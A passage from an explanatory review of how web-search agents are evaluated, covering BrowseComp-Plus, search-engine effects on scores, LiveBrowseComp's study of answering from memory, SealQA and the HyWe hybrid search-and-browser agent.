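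Results from the agent that Hua and colleagues tested suggest that the number of searches may now matter less than what each search returns. The agent averaged 2.4 searches per question across FRAMES and MuSiQue, despite its limit of eight. Adding a fourth passage to each search left its FRAMES score at 59.2%. Replacing the third passage with table rows and short excerpts that kept their headings raised the score to 64.4%, and the gains were largest on the kinds of question that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong even with the correct articles. Ordinary text extraction often separates a number from the column heading that explains it, and searching the same text again won't restore the heading.

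One search can be enough when a question names its subject. The same small model scored 83.6% with a single search on SimpleQA questions, which each ask for one fact. Outside FRAMES, the evidence for letting a model search repeatedly is mixed. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites a comparison by Ferrazzi and colleagues in which neither agents nor improved fixed pipelines were always better, and the agents cost up to 3.6 times as much. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, and its agent never took more than three turns.

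## BrowseComp-Plus: changing the search engine while the agent stays the same

The FRAMES study varied the number of searches but used one search engine throughout. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave the same agents the same questions with different search engines, and let each agent decide how often to search.

The search engine's effect on an agent's score is hard to isolate on the live web because commercial engines don't disclose how they rank pages, and their results change from day to day. If one agent scores 50% with one engine in March and another scores 60% with a different engine in June, the second agent may be better at research, or it may just have had better search results. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in BrowseComp-Plus by building a fixed collection of documents that anyone can download and search with any method.

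### Questions that are hard to look up

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. A typical question gives several vague clues and asks what they describe. One of OpenAI's published examples, quoted on OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* results page, asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, was once helped by selfless ascetics, and had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man.

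Someone who already knows the name can check the clues in a few minutes. Finding the name is much harder, because many characters are funny and none of the clues includes a name to search for. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't solve the questions.

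### Building the collection

BrowseComp has questions and answers but no supporting web pages. To find some, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it search for pages that support each clue. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page o3 had cited. Some of the addresses were made up.

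Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supports each clue and judged whether the documents were enough to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for more for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. About three of these are "gold" documents, which contain the answer at least implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a list of the papers counts even if the page doesn't give the total.

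The checks also exposed errors in BrowseComp, including a question that treats an author and an actor with the same name as one person. The researchers removed 13 questions with ambiguous answers and 42 that need distances from Google Maps.

BrowseComp-Plus adds misleading documents to its collection because one made up only of evidence would be too easy to search. To find them, it used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler ones and downloaded up to 100 Google results for each simpler question. The prompt uses the Plastic Man question as an example, and one of the simpler questions is which fictional characters are known for their humor. Searching for that returns pages about many other characters who fit this clue but not the rest. The final collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each.

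### Keyword search and embedding search

Chen and colleagues compared BM25, the keyword method from the FRAMES study, with several newer methods. BM25 gives a document a score for each word in the query and adds up the scores. In the version described by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, the score for one word is

log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L))

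The first factor gives rare words more weight. N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of this size, a word found in ten documents has about 13 times the weight of a word found in half of them. In the second factor, f is how often the word occurs in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The setting k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents.

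BM25 matches words, not meanings. If a page says that monks helped Plastic Man, the query word "ascetics" adds nothing to its score.

*Embedding search* can make that connection. It compares vectors, as the retriever of Lewis and colleagues did. The embedding model is trained to produce similar vectors for texts with similar meanings, so a query about ascetics can find a page about monks. The strongest embedding model in the study was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with about 8 billion parameters.

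When the full question was used as the query, BM25's top five results included 1.2% of the evidence documents on average, compared with 14.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the top 1,000 results, these figures rose to 14% and 77%. An agent would therefore usually need several searches with either method.

The agents write their own queries. Each search returns five documents, which Chen and colleagues cut to the first 512 tokens each (roughly 400 words) to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, this removes the answer from every gold document, so the agent would have to infer or remember it.

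### What a better search engine adds

The table shows accuracy with each search method. For the runs with embeddings, the last two columns give the share of evidence documents that the agent's searches returned and the average number of searches per question.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Evidence found | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
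| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.7% | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 47.3% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 40.2% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 6.0 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

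Every model did better with embeddings than with BM25. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B each gained 14.2 points, or 118 questions, while GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models gained more than 20 points and more than doubled their scores. The models also made slightly fewer searches with embeddings. GPT-5's average fell from 23.2 searches to 21.7, and the cost of its full run fell from $400 to $361.

The search engine can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 with BM25 but 6.7 points behind it with embeddings. A reversal that large is unlikely to be chance on 830 questions. If a live-web test gave each model a different engine, this effect could be mistaken for a difference in skill.

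Still, the choice of model mattered more than the search engine. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, well above GPT-4.1's 35.4% with embeddings.

Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B gained only about seven points from the better engine, probably because they hardly used it. Search-R1's training questions needed only a few facts, which may explain why it stopped after one or two searches. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, so it must have skipped searching on some, despite the instruction in its prompt to use the tool.

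### More searching or a larger model

GPT-5 searched far more often than Qwen3-32B, but it is also a much stronger model. To separate the effect of searching more from that of model size, Chen and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the results with embeddings.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches |
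|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | High | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | High | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

The smaller model at high effort was almost ten points more accurate than the larger model at low effort. Most of the smaller model's improvement came between low and medium effort, where it made about 12 more searches and its accuracy rose by 16.5 points. From medium to high effort, it made another ten searches and gained less than five points.

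At medium effort, the larger model was almost eight points more accurate than the smaller one, although both found similar shares of the evidence. The larger model may have used the evidence better or been able to answer more questions without it.

A higher effort setting also makes the model reason for longer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search count. With more reasoning, the model may write better queries or check more carefully whether a candidate fits all the clues. Search count also predicts little about accuracy across different models. o3 and gpt-oss-20B at high effort both searched about 24 times per question, but o3 scored 63.5% and the smaller model scored 34.6%.

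A cleaner test limits the searches without changing the effort setting. OpenRouter did this in August 2026 with BrowseComp on the live web. With Perplexity as the search engine, Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% with a budget of one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. (One turn can include more than one search.) GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3%, 65.2% and 82.4% with the same budgets.

The one-turn scores may understate what a model can learn from a single round of searching. In a sample run on the Plastic Man question, the model used its one turn for two broad searches and stopped without answering, which scores zero. OpenRouter's runs also cover different numbers of questions, though that is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 50 points.

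### Giving the model every document

Chen and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval, in which the prompt includes all the evidence documents for a question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with embeddings. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. The documents for 50 questions were too long for Qwen3-32B to read at once. Without those questions, its score would be about 89%.

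Both models could usually work out the answer once they had the right documents, so most of their failures came from the search. On FRAMES, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro still made many errors when given all the correct articles, often in arithmetic or reading tables. BrowseComp questions require less arithmetic and table reading, and they are hard mostly because the right pages are hard to find.

Even a perfect search engine might not bring an agent to 93.5%, because the oracle test also removes the need to sort good documents from bad. The prompt has about six documents, all relevant. A searching agent has to recognize a useful document among misleading ones, perhaps before it has any idea what the answer is. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked how four models used supporting evidence that their searches had returned from this collection. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within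 the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this: Claude Opus 4 found 51% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 only 37%, but their accuracy was almost the same.

Some of the failures came from cutting documents off at 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. It opened about two documents per question, but it also searched slightly more often, so the extra reading may not account for the whole gain. Qwen3-32B improved by only 1.3 points, but it opened just one document for every four questions.

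### BM25 with better settings

BM25 performed poorly partly because of how Chen and colleagues had configured it. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) compared the usual settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, with k₁ = 25 and b = 1. The usual settings suit short passages, but many documents in this collection are thousands of words long.

With the formula's usual values, ten mentions of a word in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one mention, so a very long page that uses many of the query's words in passing can outrank a shorter page about the right subject. With the new values, ten mentions count 7.4 times as much as one. A document ten times the average length also needs ten times as many mentions to get the same score as one of average length, so the score depends on how densely a page uses the query's words.

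The new settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on 100 questions. Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using questions from the benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on another collection.

Hsu and colleagues' agent, Pi-Serini, can also look further down a list of up to 1,000 results and open documents. With GPT-5 and BM25, it scored 74.6% on the full benchmark. The original GPT-5 runs, regraded with Hsu and colleagues' judge model, scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with embeddings. The 14-point gap that Chen and colleagues found is therefore between two particular setups, and it probably overstates the advantage of embeddings over keyword search. Pi-Serini's score doesn't show that the two search methods are equally good, though, because the original agent with embeddings couldn't read past the first 512 tokens of a document.

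The best Pi-Serini run used GPT-5.5 and scored 83.1%. Its searches returned long lists of results that together contained 94.7% of the evidence documents. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% of the evidence documents and opened or cited 58.9%. With lists this long, the agent's choice of what to read matters more than whether the engine can find the evidence.

### What the collection leaves out

The original study has no closed-book scores, so it can't show how much the models could answer from memory. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-book score for a 30-billion-parameter research model, which answered 4.6% of the questions without tools and 62.6% with a basic embedding search. Larger models can answer more from memory, and LiveBrowseComp reports much higher closed-book scores on the original BrowseComp questions.

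BrowseComp-Plus leaves out about a third of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because o3 and the annotators couldn't assemble a complete set of supporting pages for them. The remaining questions may be easier to research than the missing ones. They may also favor models that search as o3 does, though GPT-5 beat o3 with both engines.

Yang and colleagues object that 100,195 documents are too few, because a real search engine has to rank the right page above millions of plausible alternatives. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with embeddings fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its accuracy with BM25 rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, possibly because a larger collection gives better estimates of which words are rare. Embeddings still did better, which Chen and colleagues take as support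 for using the small collection. But the advantage over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and the test covered only Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, the two weakest agents.

The collection also has no interactive pages. An agent can't set a date filter or measure a distance on a map, so BrowseComp-Plus can't show what operating a browser would add. The same is partly true of the original BrowseComp, which Cai and colleagues describe as a test of gathering information across websites.

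### Scores in 2026

Vuong and colleagues got the highest recent score on BrowseComp-Plus, 94.9%, with GPT-5.4 in November 2026. Their program, CORE, uses embeddings to pick 300 passages. A second model then compares the words of the query with the words of each passage, and the agent receives only the best-matching snippet from each of the top ten passages. The agent can ask for more of the surrounding text, and CORE doesn't show it the same snippet twice.

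Two other programs using the same model and passage index scored 91.5% and 84.7%. The lower-scoring program returned about 26,000 tokens per search, compared with 3,400 for CORE, and GPT-5.4 searched 4.5 times per question with it, compared with 16.8 times with CORE. The way a program presents search results can therefore change the score by ten points, although some of CORE's lead probably comes from its second ranking step.

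GPT-5.4's 94.9% is higher than GPT-4.1's score with all the evidence in the prompt, and it leaves little room for improvement on this collection. Larger collections are still difficult. Vuong and colleagues also tested 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions on a collection of 553 million web documents, where GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 68.4%, missing 18 questions. At its error rate on the small collection, it would have missed about three, though these 57 questions may not be typical.

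Scores on the live web have also passed 90%. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed these results in October 2026:

| System | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |

The companies that made the models reported these scores, using different tools and budgets. Claude Opus 5, for example, could open pages, run code and process up to 10 million tokens per question. It did almost as well in OpenRouter's test, where it scored 89.0% with 25 turns and only excerpts from the search results.

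OpenRouter's results also show that the search engine still matters. With the same 25-turn budget, Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity, 86.3% with Parallel and 82.2% with Exa. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, ranged from 74.0% with Perplexity to 56.0% with Parallel, although the Perplexity figure comes from only 100 questions. The top five systems on the leaderboard are less than two points apart, which is smaller than the gap between any two of Opus 5's scores.

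## LiveBrowseComp: how much of a search score is memory

The best agents now answer more than 90% of BrowseComp's questions, but that score doesn't show how many answers they found by searching and how many they already suspected before their first search. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, tries to separate the two. The researchers tested the models without tools, then with tools but with every helpful document deleted, and finally traced where the agents' queries came from. They concluded that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, which they call *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. They also built a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on facts too recent for the models to have learned.

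### Answering without tools

In the first test, six models had four tries at each question on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the expert-level academic test Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants with tools. Without tools, the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once (pass@4) averaged 38.9%. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with Kimi K2.6 scoring highest on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp itself, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%.

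Some of these scores are weak evidence about search. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% on it without tools and only 8 points higher with them. The scores on BrowseComp are more surprising, because its questions are supposed to require long searches.

However, pass@4 can make a model's memory look more reliable than it is. The study reports closed-book BrowseComp results only as pass@4, so MiniMax's average score per try is unknown. If MiniMax solved each question it got right on only one of the four tries, its average would be 44.5/4, or about 11%. If it solved the same questions every time, its average would be 44.5%. If the tries are independent, the expected average is at least 1 − (1 − 0.445)^(1/4), or 13.7%. With tools, MiniMax averaged 60.4% per try, so memory alone could match anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly three quarters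 of that score.

The pass@4 scores set a minimum on how many questions required a search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of BrowseComp without tools and 69.8% with them. Even if it kept every question it could answer from memory, the other 49.4 points, or 71% of its score with tools, came from questions it had missed on all four closed-book tries. For MiniMax, the same calculation gives 28.5 of 73.0 points, or 39%. The DeepSeek figure may be too high, because the researchers turned off that model's thinking mode in the closed-book test, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length before answering.

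Some of the same researchers had made this kind of comparison three months earlier in *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which described the agent program that the later study used. Their own 30-billion-parameter model scored lowest of the compared systems without tools and improved substantially with them, which they took as a sign that it really searches. But a small model also knows less, and a low closed-book score leaves more room for a gain. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about scientific papers and also found that those with weaker closed-book scores tended to gain more from tools, though three models did worse with tools than without.

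*UniBrowse* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers with tool use on five benchmarks whose questions involve images. The table shows average accuracy for some of its models.

| Model | Direct answer | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.6% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.2% | 50.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 36.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 | 33.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.6% | 43.9% |

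Kimi K2.5 and Seed 2.0 Pro score almost the same without tools but differ by nearly 12 points with them. The small Qwen model scores 11 points below GPT-5 without tools and slightly above it with them. On these questions, a model's score without tools is a poor guide to how well it browses.

Direct scores also vary by benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.6% on MMSearch without tools, but only 16.7% on MM-BrowseComp, where tools raised its score to 46.3%. Direct scores include answers the model can work out from the picture, so they overstate how much it answers from memory.

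GPT-5 scored one or two points lower with tools than without on two of the five benchmarks. One of those drops, on MMSearch+, is doubtful because the table lists identical tool scores for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both MMSearch+ and MMSearch, which looks like a copying error.

### Searching when nothing can be found

In the second test, the researchers removed the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving the agents only irrelevant and misleading ones to search. The table shows the fall in average pass@4 for each model.

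| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | pass@4 with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent would discount the useless results and keep a plausible answer it already had. Every model did worse with these results than without a search tool, so the paper infers that misleading documents lead agents to abandon correct guesses.

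The instructions may explain part of the drop, since the closed-book prompt encourages guessing and the default search prompt discourages it. The search prompt also requires the agent to check claims against several credible sources, so the agent may discard a remembered answer that it can't confirm. The two Kimi models used a different search prompt and had the lowest scores, so the wording of the default prompt can't explain the whole drop. A fairer test would let the agents guess after a failed search, or give the closed-book models the stricter instructions.

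The study doesn't report whether the agents gave wrong answers or none, though the two outcomes are very different for a user. Even the best closed-book model missed more than half of the questions on all four tries, so an agent that withholds an unconfirmed guess may be doing the right thing.

Evidence from smaller models suggests that wrong answers are more likely than abstentions when evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) removed the key passages for questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and told the models that they could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions. After training with the Search-R1 method, whose exact-match reward favors guessing over abstaining, it abstained on between 3% and 14%. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

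In another experiment, Yang, Zeng and Li left the correct passage in place and added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. This overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers across the models, mainly because the copies filled the top search results and the agent then stopped searching. In three models examined more closely, agents adopted the false answer 70% to 85% of the time when they never retrieved the correct passage, and 25% to 34% of the time when they did. Questions whose key passage is easy to find may also be easier in other ways, but the large gap suggests that agents can often reject misleading text if they also see good evidence, which they never do in the test with the evidence removed.

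### When real search results mislead

Deleting documents is artificial, but ordinary search engines also return pages that don't help. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which Google returns either conflicting answers or no correct answer. The hardest 111 form a subset called Seal-0, made up of questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all 10 to 15 attempts, with and without browsing. The table shows accuracy on all 254 questions.

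| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (high effort) | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

The four OpenAI models used ChatGPT's built-in search. DeepSeek-R1 had no search tool, so a program pasted Google results into its prompt, as in single-step retrieval, and its score halved. On questions about facts from before 2024, its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8%, because with the search results it missed many questions it had answered correctly from memory. On questions about 2025, its accuracy rose only from zero to 5.4%.

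The size of this effect is uncertain. A second table in the same paper shows DeepSeek-R1 falling only from 19.3% to 15.4%. The model also declined to answer more often than the OpenAI models did, so not every lost point was a wrong answer.

DeepSeek-R1 fell 11.8 points below its closed-book score when no search result contained the correct answer, and 11.1 points when correct and misleading answers appeared together. GPT-4.1 gained 3.7 and 6.9 points in the same two cases. Bad results therefore don't always push a model below its closed-book score, even on questions that people wrote to cause such a drop.

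Search narrowed GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-mini from 21 points to less than four, as one would expect if the larger model's main advantage were its memory. But Pham and colleagues tested both models after publishing the questions and answers, and warn that an agent with web access could have found them. On Seal-0, GPT-5 scored 15.3% without search and 43.2% with it.

The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers with free use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best of them reached 64%. OpenAI's o3 scored 28% on the same sample.

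### Where the queries come from

The third test classifies each of the agents' search queries by where its key information first appeared. The researchers counted a query as model-originated if that information first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated. The share rose as the search went on, to 70–80% according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, which describes the study's charts.

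The researchers read this as a sign that agents follow their own hunches instead of the evidence. But BrowseComp questions almost require hunches. The question about the fictional character who breaks the fourth wall doesn't include anyone's name, so a person might think of Plastic Man, then search for his origin story to check whether ascetics helped him. That query counts as model-originated because the searcher thought of the name. Searching this way is also efficient, since the clues are hard to look up but easy to check against a name.

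Checking guesses can add many correct answers even if the agent discovers nothing new. A model that gives the right answer on one try in four has it among its candidates but can't identify which one is right. An agent that generated all of MiniMax's closed-book candidates in one run and checked them perfectly would score 44.5%. If MiniMax's closed-book average is close to 14%, search would add about 30 points just by checking answers recalled from memory.

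A guess that the agent never checks is more worrying. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell the two apart. Its program turns a search log into a graph that links each query, and each fact in the answer, to the earlier results that support it. Anything without a source in the question or the results gets a link to "prior knowledge". On 100 logs that people had also mapped by hand, the program's links scored 86% on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious links.

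Sang and colleagues applied this to 1,350 runs by five agents. Correct answers tended to rely less on unverified prior knowledge and to come from searches that had covered more of the question's clues, though some agents gave unverified answers that happened to be right. The graphs also show agents building on what they find. On BrowseComp, the median run of one agent, MiroThinker, had 103 queries and chains about 26 steps long, in which each query drew on an earlier result or responded to a failed search. This suggests that MiroThinker does more than confirm its first idea, though the other four agents built shorter chains, with medians between 2 and 16 steps.

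Premature confirmation does happen. In *K-BrowseComp*, a set of Korean browsing questions, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe "candidate capture", in which an agent that has settled on a candidate searches for support and treats unchecked clues as satisfied. In one example, the agent had to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. It began with the lyrics, settled on the wrong drama, *My Lawyer, Mr. Jo*, and returned a song from that soundtrack. The candidate can come from a search result as easily as from memory, so removing a model's prior knowledge wouldn't prevent this.

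*LiveBrowseComp* also found that agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it only 25% to 32% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yang, Zeng and Li's finding that agents resist false claims fairly well once they have the right passage, because the two studies measure different things. In the *EchoSpec* questions, one passage states the answer. A BrowseComp-Plus question has about six evidence documents, many of which support only a single clue, and an agent may not need one that confirms something it already knows. The count also misses any document that the agent returns to later.

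### Questions about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp is meant to keep models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. The facts come from six constantly updated sources covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes.

Recent facts can still be famous, so the researchers kept only obscure ones. A film, for example, was rated more obscure if it had few votes on the film database and no box-office revenue. They also removed facts that could change within the 90 days, such as league standings.

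The question writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions to learn how difficult their own should be. One of their questions asks for the title of a film from two production companies. One company is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name. The film is about diaspora and the search for home, and its director also plays the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. A model's training data may cover zero-based budgeting, but it can't cover the film if training ended before the release.

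Other workers then checked each question in three ways:

- **The answer is correct and unique.** They followed the writer's sources and tested alternative answers proposed by four models, which had each tried the question eight times with search.
- **The question is hard.** Three people tried to solve it, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.
- **The question needs recent information.** They looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found a substitute for every recent page.

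To compare the difficulty of LiveBrowseComp and BrowseComp, a separate group of people tried questions from both and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time.

### Scores without the help of memory

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, a page reader and, for some models, a few other tools, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% per try.

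| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
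| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The researchers attribute the drop to agents no longer being able to rely on memory, since people found the two sets of questions equally hard. They also found that many BrowseComp runs ended after very few steps, as if the agent had only needed to confirm a guess, and that such runs were rare on the new questions. This is some of the best evidence for their view, although the 30-minute screening may also have reduced short runs by removing questions that could be solved quickly.

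If memory explains the drop, models with higher closed-book scores should lose more points. The data support this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3 between closed-book score and drop across the six models. MiniMax had about twice the closed-book score of the other five models in the second test, but its drop of 32.4 points is close to theirs.

This doesn't rule memory out, because a model can benefit from memory without knowing the final answer. It may recognize what a clue refers to, or know enough about a field to list likely candidates. A closed-book score doesn't measure that kind of help. Such memory also helps little when the answer is an eight-minute film released last month.

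The tools may also explain some of the drop. All the agents used the same search service, and obscure new pages may be harder to find there than older ones. People with a normal browser can use a film database's own search page, which an agent that only reads text may not be able to use.

Scores can also drop sharply on questions that don't depend on recent facts. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on their 300 human-written Korean questions, compared with a published 84.4% on BrowseComp. Again, the drop has several possible causes, since the model was limited to ten searches per question and may know less about Korean topics.

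DeepSeek v3.2 causes most of the disagreement between the two benchmarks' rankings. It rose from last place to sixth, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. The scores in the table above give 0.77, or 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

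That model's BrowseComp score may not be a fair starting point. Chu and colleagues had already listed the same scores in February, 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2 and 60.6% for Kimi K2.5, so at least part of the BrowseComp column may come from earlier runs with different software. Their table also shows DeepSeek v3.2 reaching 67.6% when a program managed its long search history. With that score, it would have ranked fifth on BrowseComp and fallen one place on the new questions.

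With 335 questions, each average also has a margin of error of up to about five points. The top four models on the new questions are within 3.2 points of one another, so their order could easily change with a different set of questions.

### How long the questions stay new

The 90-day limit is counted from the day the researchers built the benchmark, so the facts are no longer new to a model trained on later data. The gap between the end of a model's training data and its release roughly shows how long this takes. Pham and colleagues list GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as September 30, 2024, and OpenAI released the model about ten months later, in August 2025. With a similar gap, new models would lack a fact from March 2026 until about the start of 2027. Obscure facts may stay unknown to models for longer, because a model can fail to learn something that appears on only a few pages.

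The answers could leak sooner because they are on Hugging Face with the questions, and an agent with web access might find them there, as some agents did with AssistantBench.

The researchers keep dated copies of the benchmark so others can repeat their tests. Over time, an old copy becomes an ordinary fixed benchmark. New copies have different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores on old ones. Regular updates also take a lot of work, because people write every question and several others check it. *LiveNewsBench* (ICML 2026) generates its questions automatically from recent news articles, which makes frequent updates easier, and people verify only a subset.

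Another approach is to remove questions that a model can already answer. *SearchArt* (2026) does this for training data. A model tries each question several times without tools, and the question keeps full priority only if every try fails. This works for old facts as well as new ones, but the result depends on the model and the number of tries. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time has an 81% chance of surviving four tries, and a later model may reliably answer it from memory. Researchers would therefore need a closed-book score for each new model they test, which requires only a few short calls per question and no searches.

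## HyWe: search tools, browser operation and switching between them

BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp contain only factual questions. Other web tasks also require an agent to act on a page. HyWeBench, released in October 2026, has 100 such tasks. One is to find the Bible verse that begins "Blessed are the poor in spirit" and play its American Sign Language video on the Deaf Bible website. A search agent found the verse but had no way to play the video. A browser-operating agent got lost in the site's menus and ran out of its 100 steps.

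Cai and colleagues built HyWe, which lets one model use both search tools and a browser. Their trained version found the verse with search tools, switched to the browser and played the video, all in nine steps.

### One model in two modes

In search mode, the model can search the web, search academic papers, and use a page reader to extract information relevant to a stated goal. In operation mode, it can click, type, scroll, drag and change tabs, and it gets a screenshot after each action. Under the search instructions, the model must open a page before relying on a search snippet, and try another candidate after about five actions without a new fact. Under the operation instructions, it must never click the same spot twice.

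A run works as follows:

1. The program starts the model in one of the modes, with a limit of 100 steps on HyWeBench.
2. It builds the model's input from the current mode's instructions, the task, a history of everything before the last switch, and the steps since then.
3. The model writes its reasoning, then uses one of the current mode's tools, switches modes or answers.
4. If the model uses a tool, the program adds the result to the record.
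5. If the model switches, the program moves the finished steps into the history and replaces the instructions and tools with those of the other mode.
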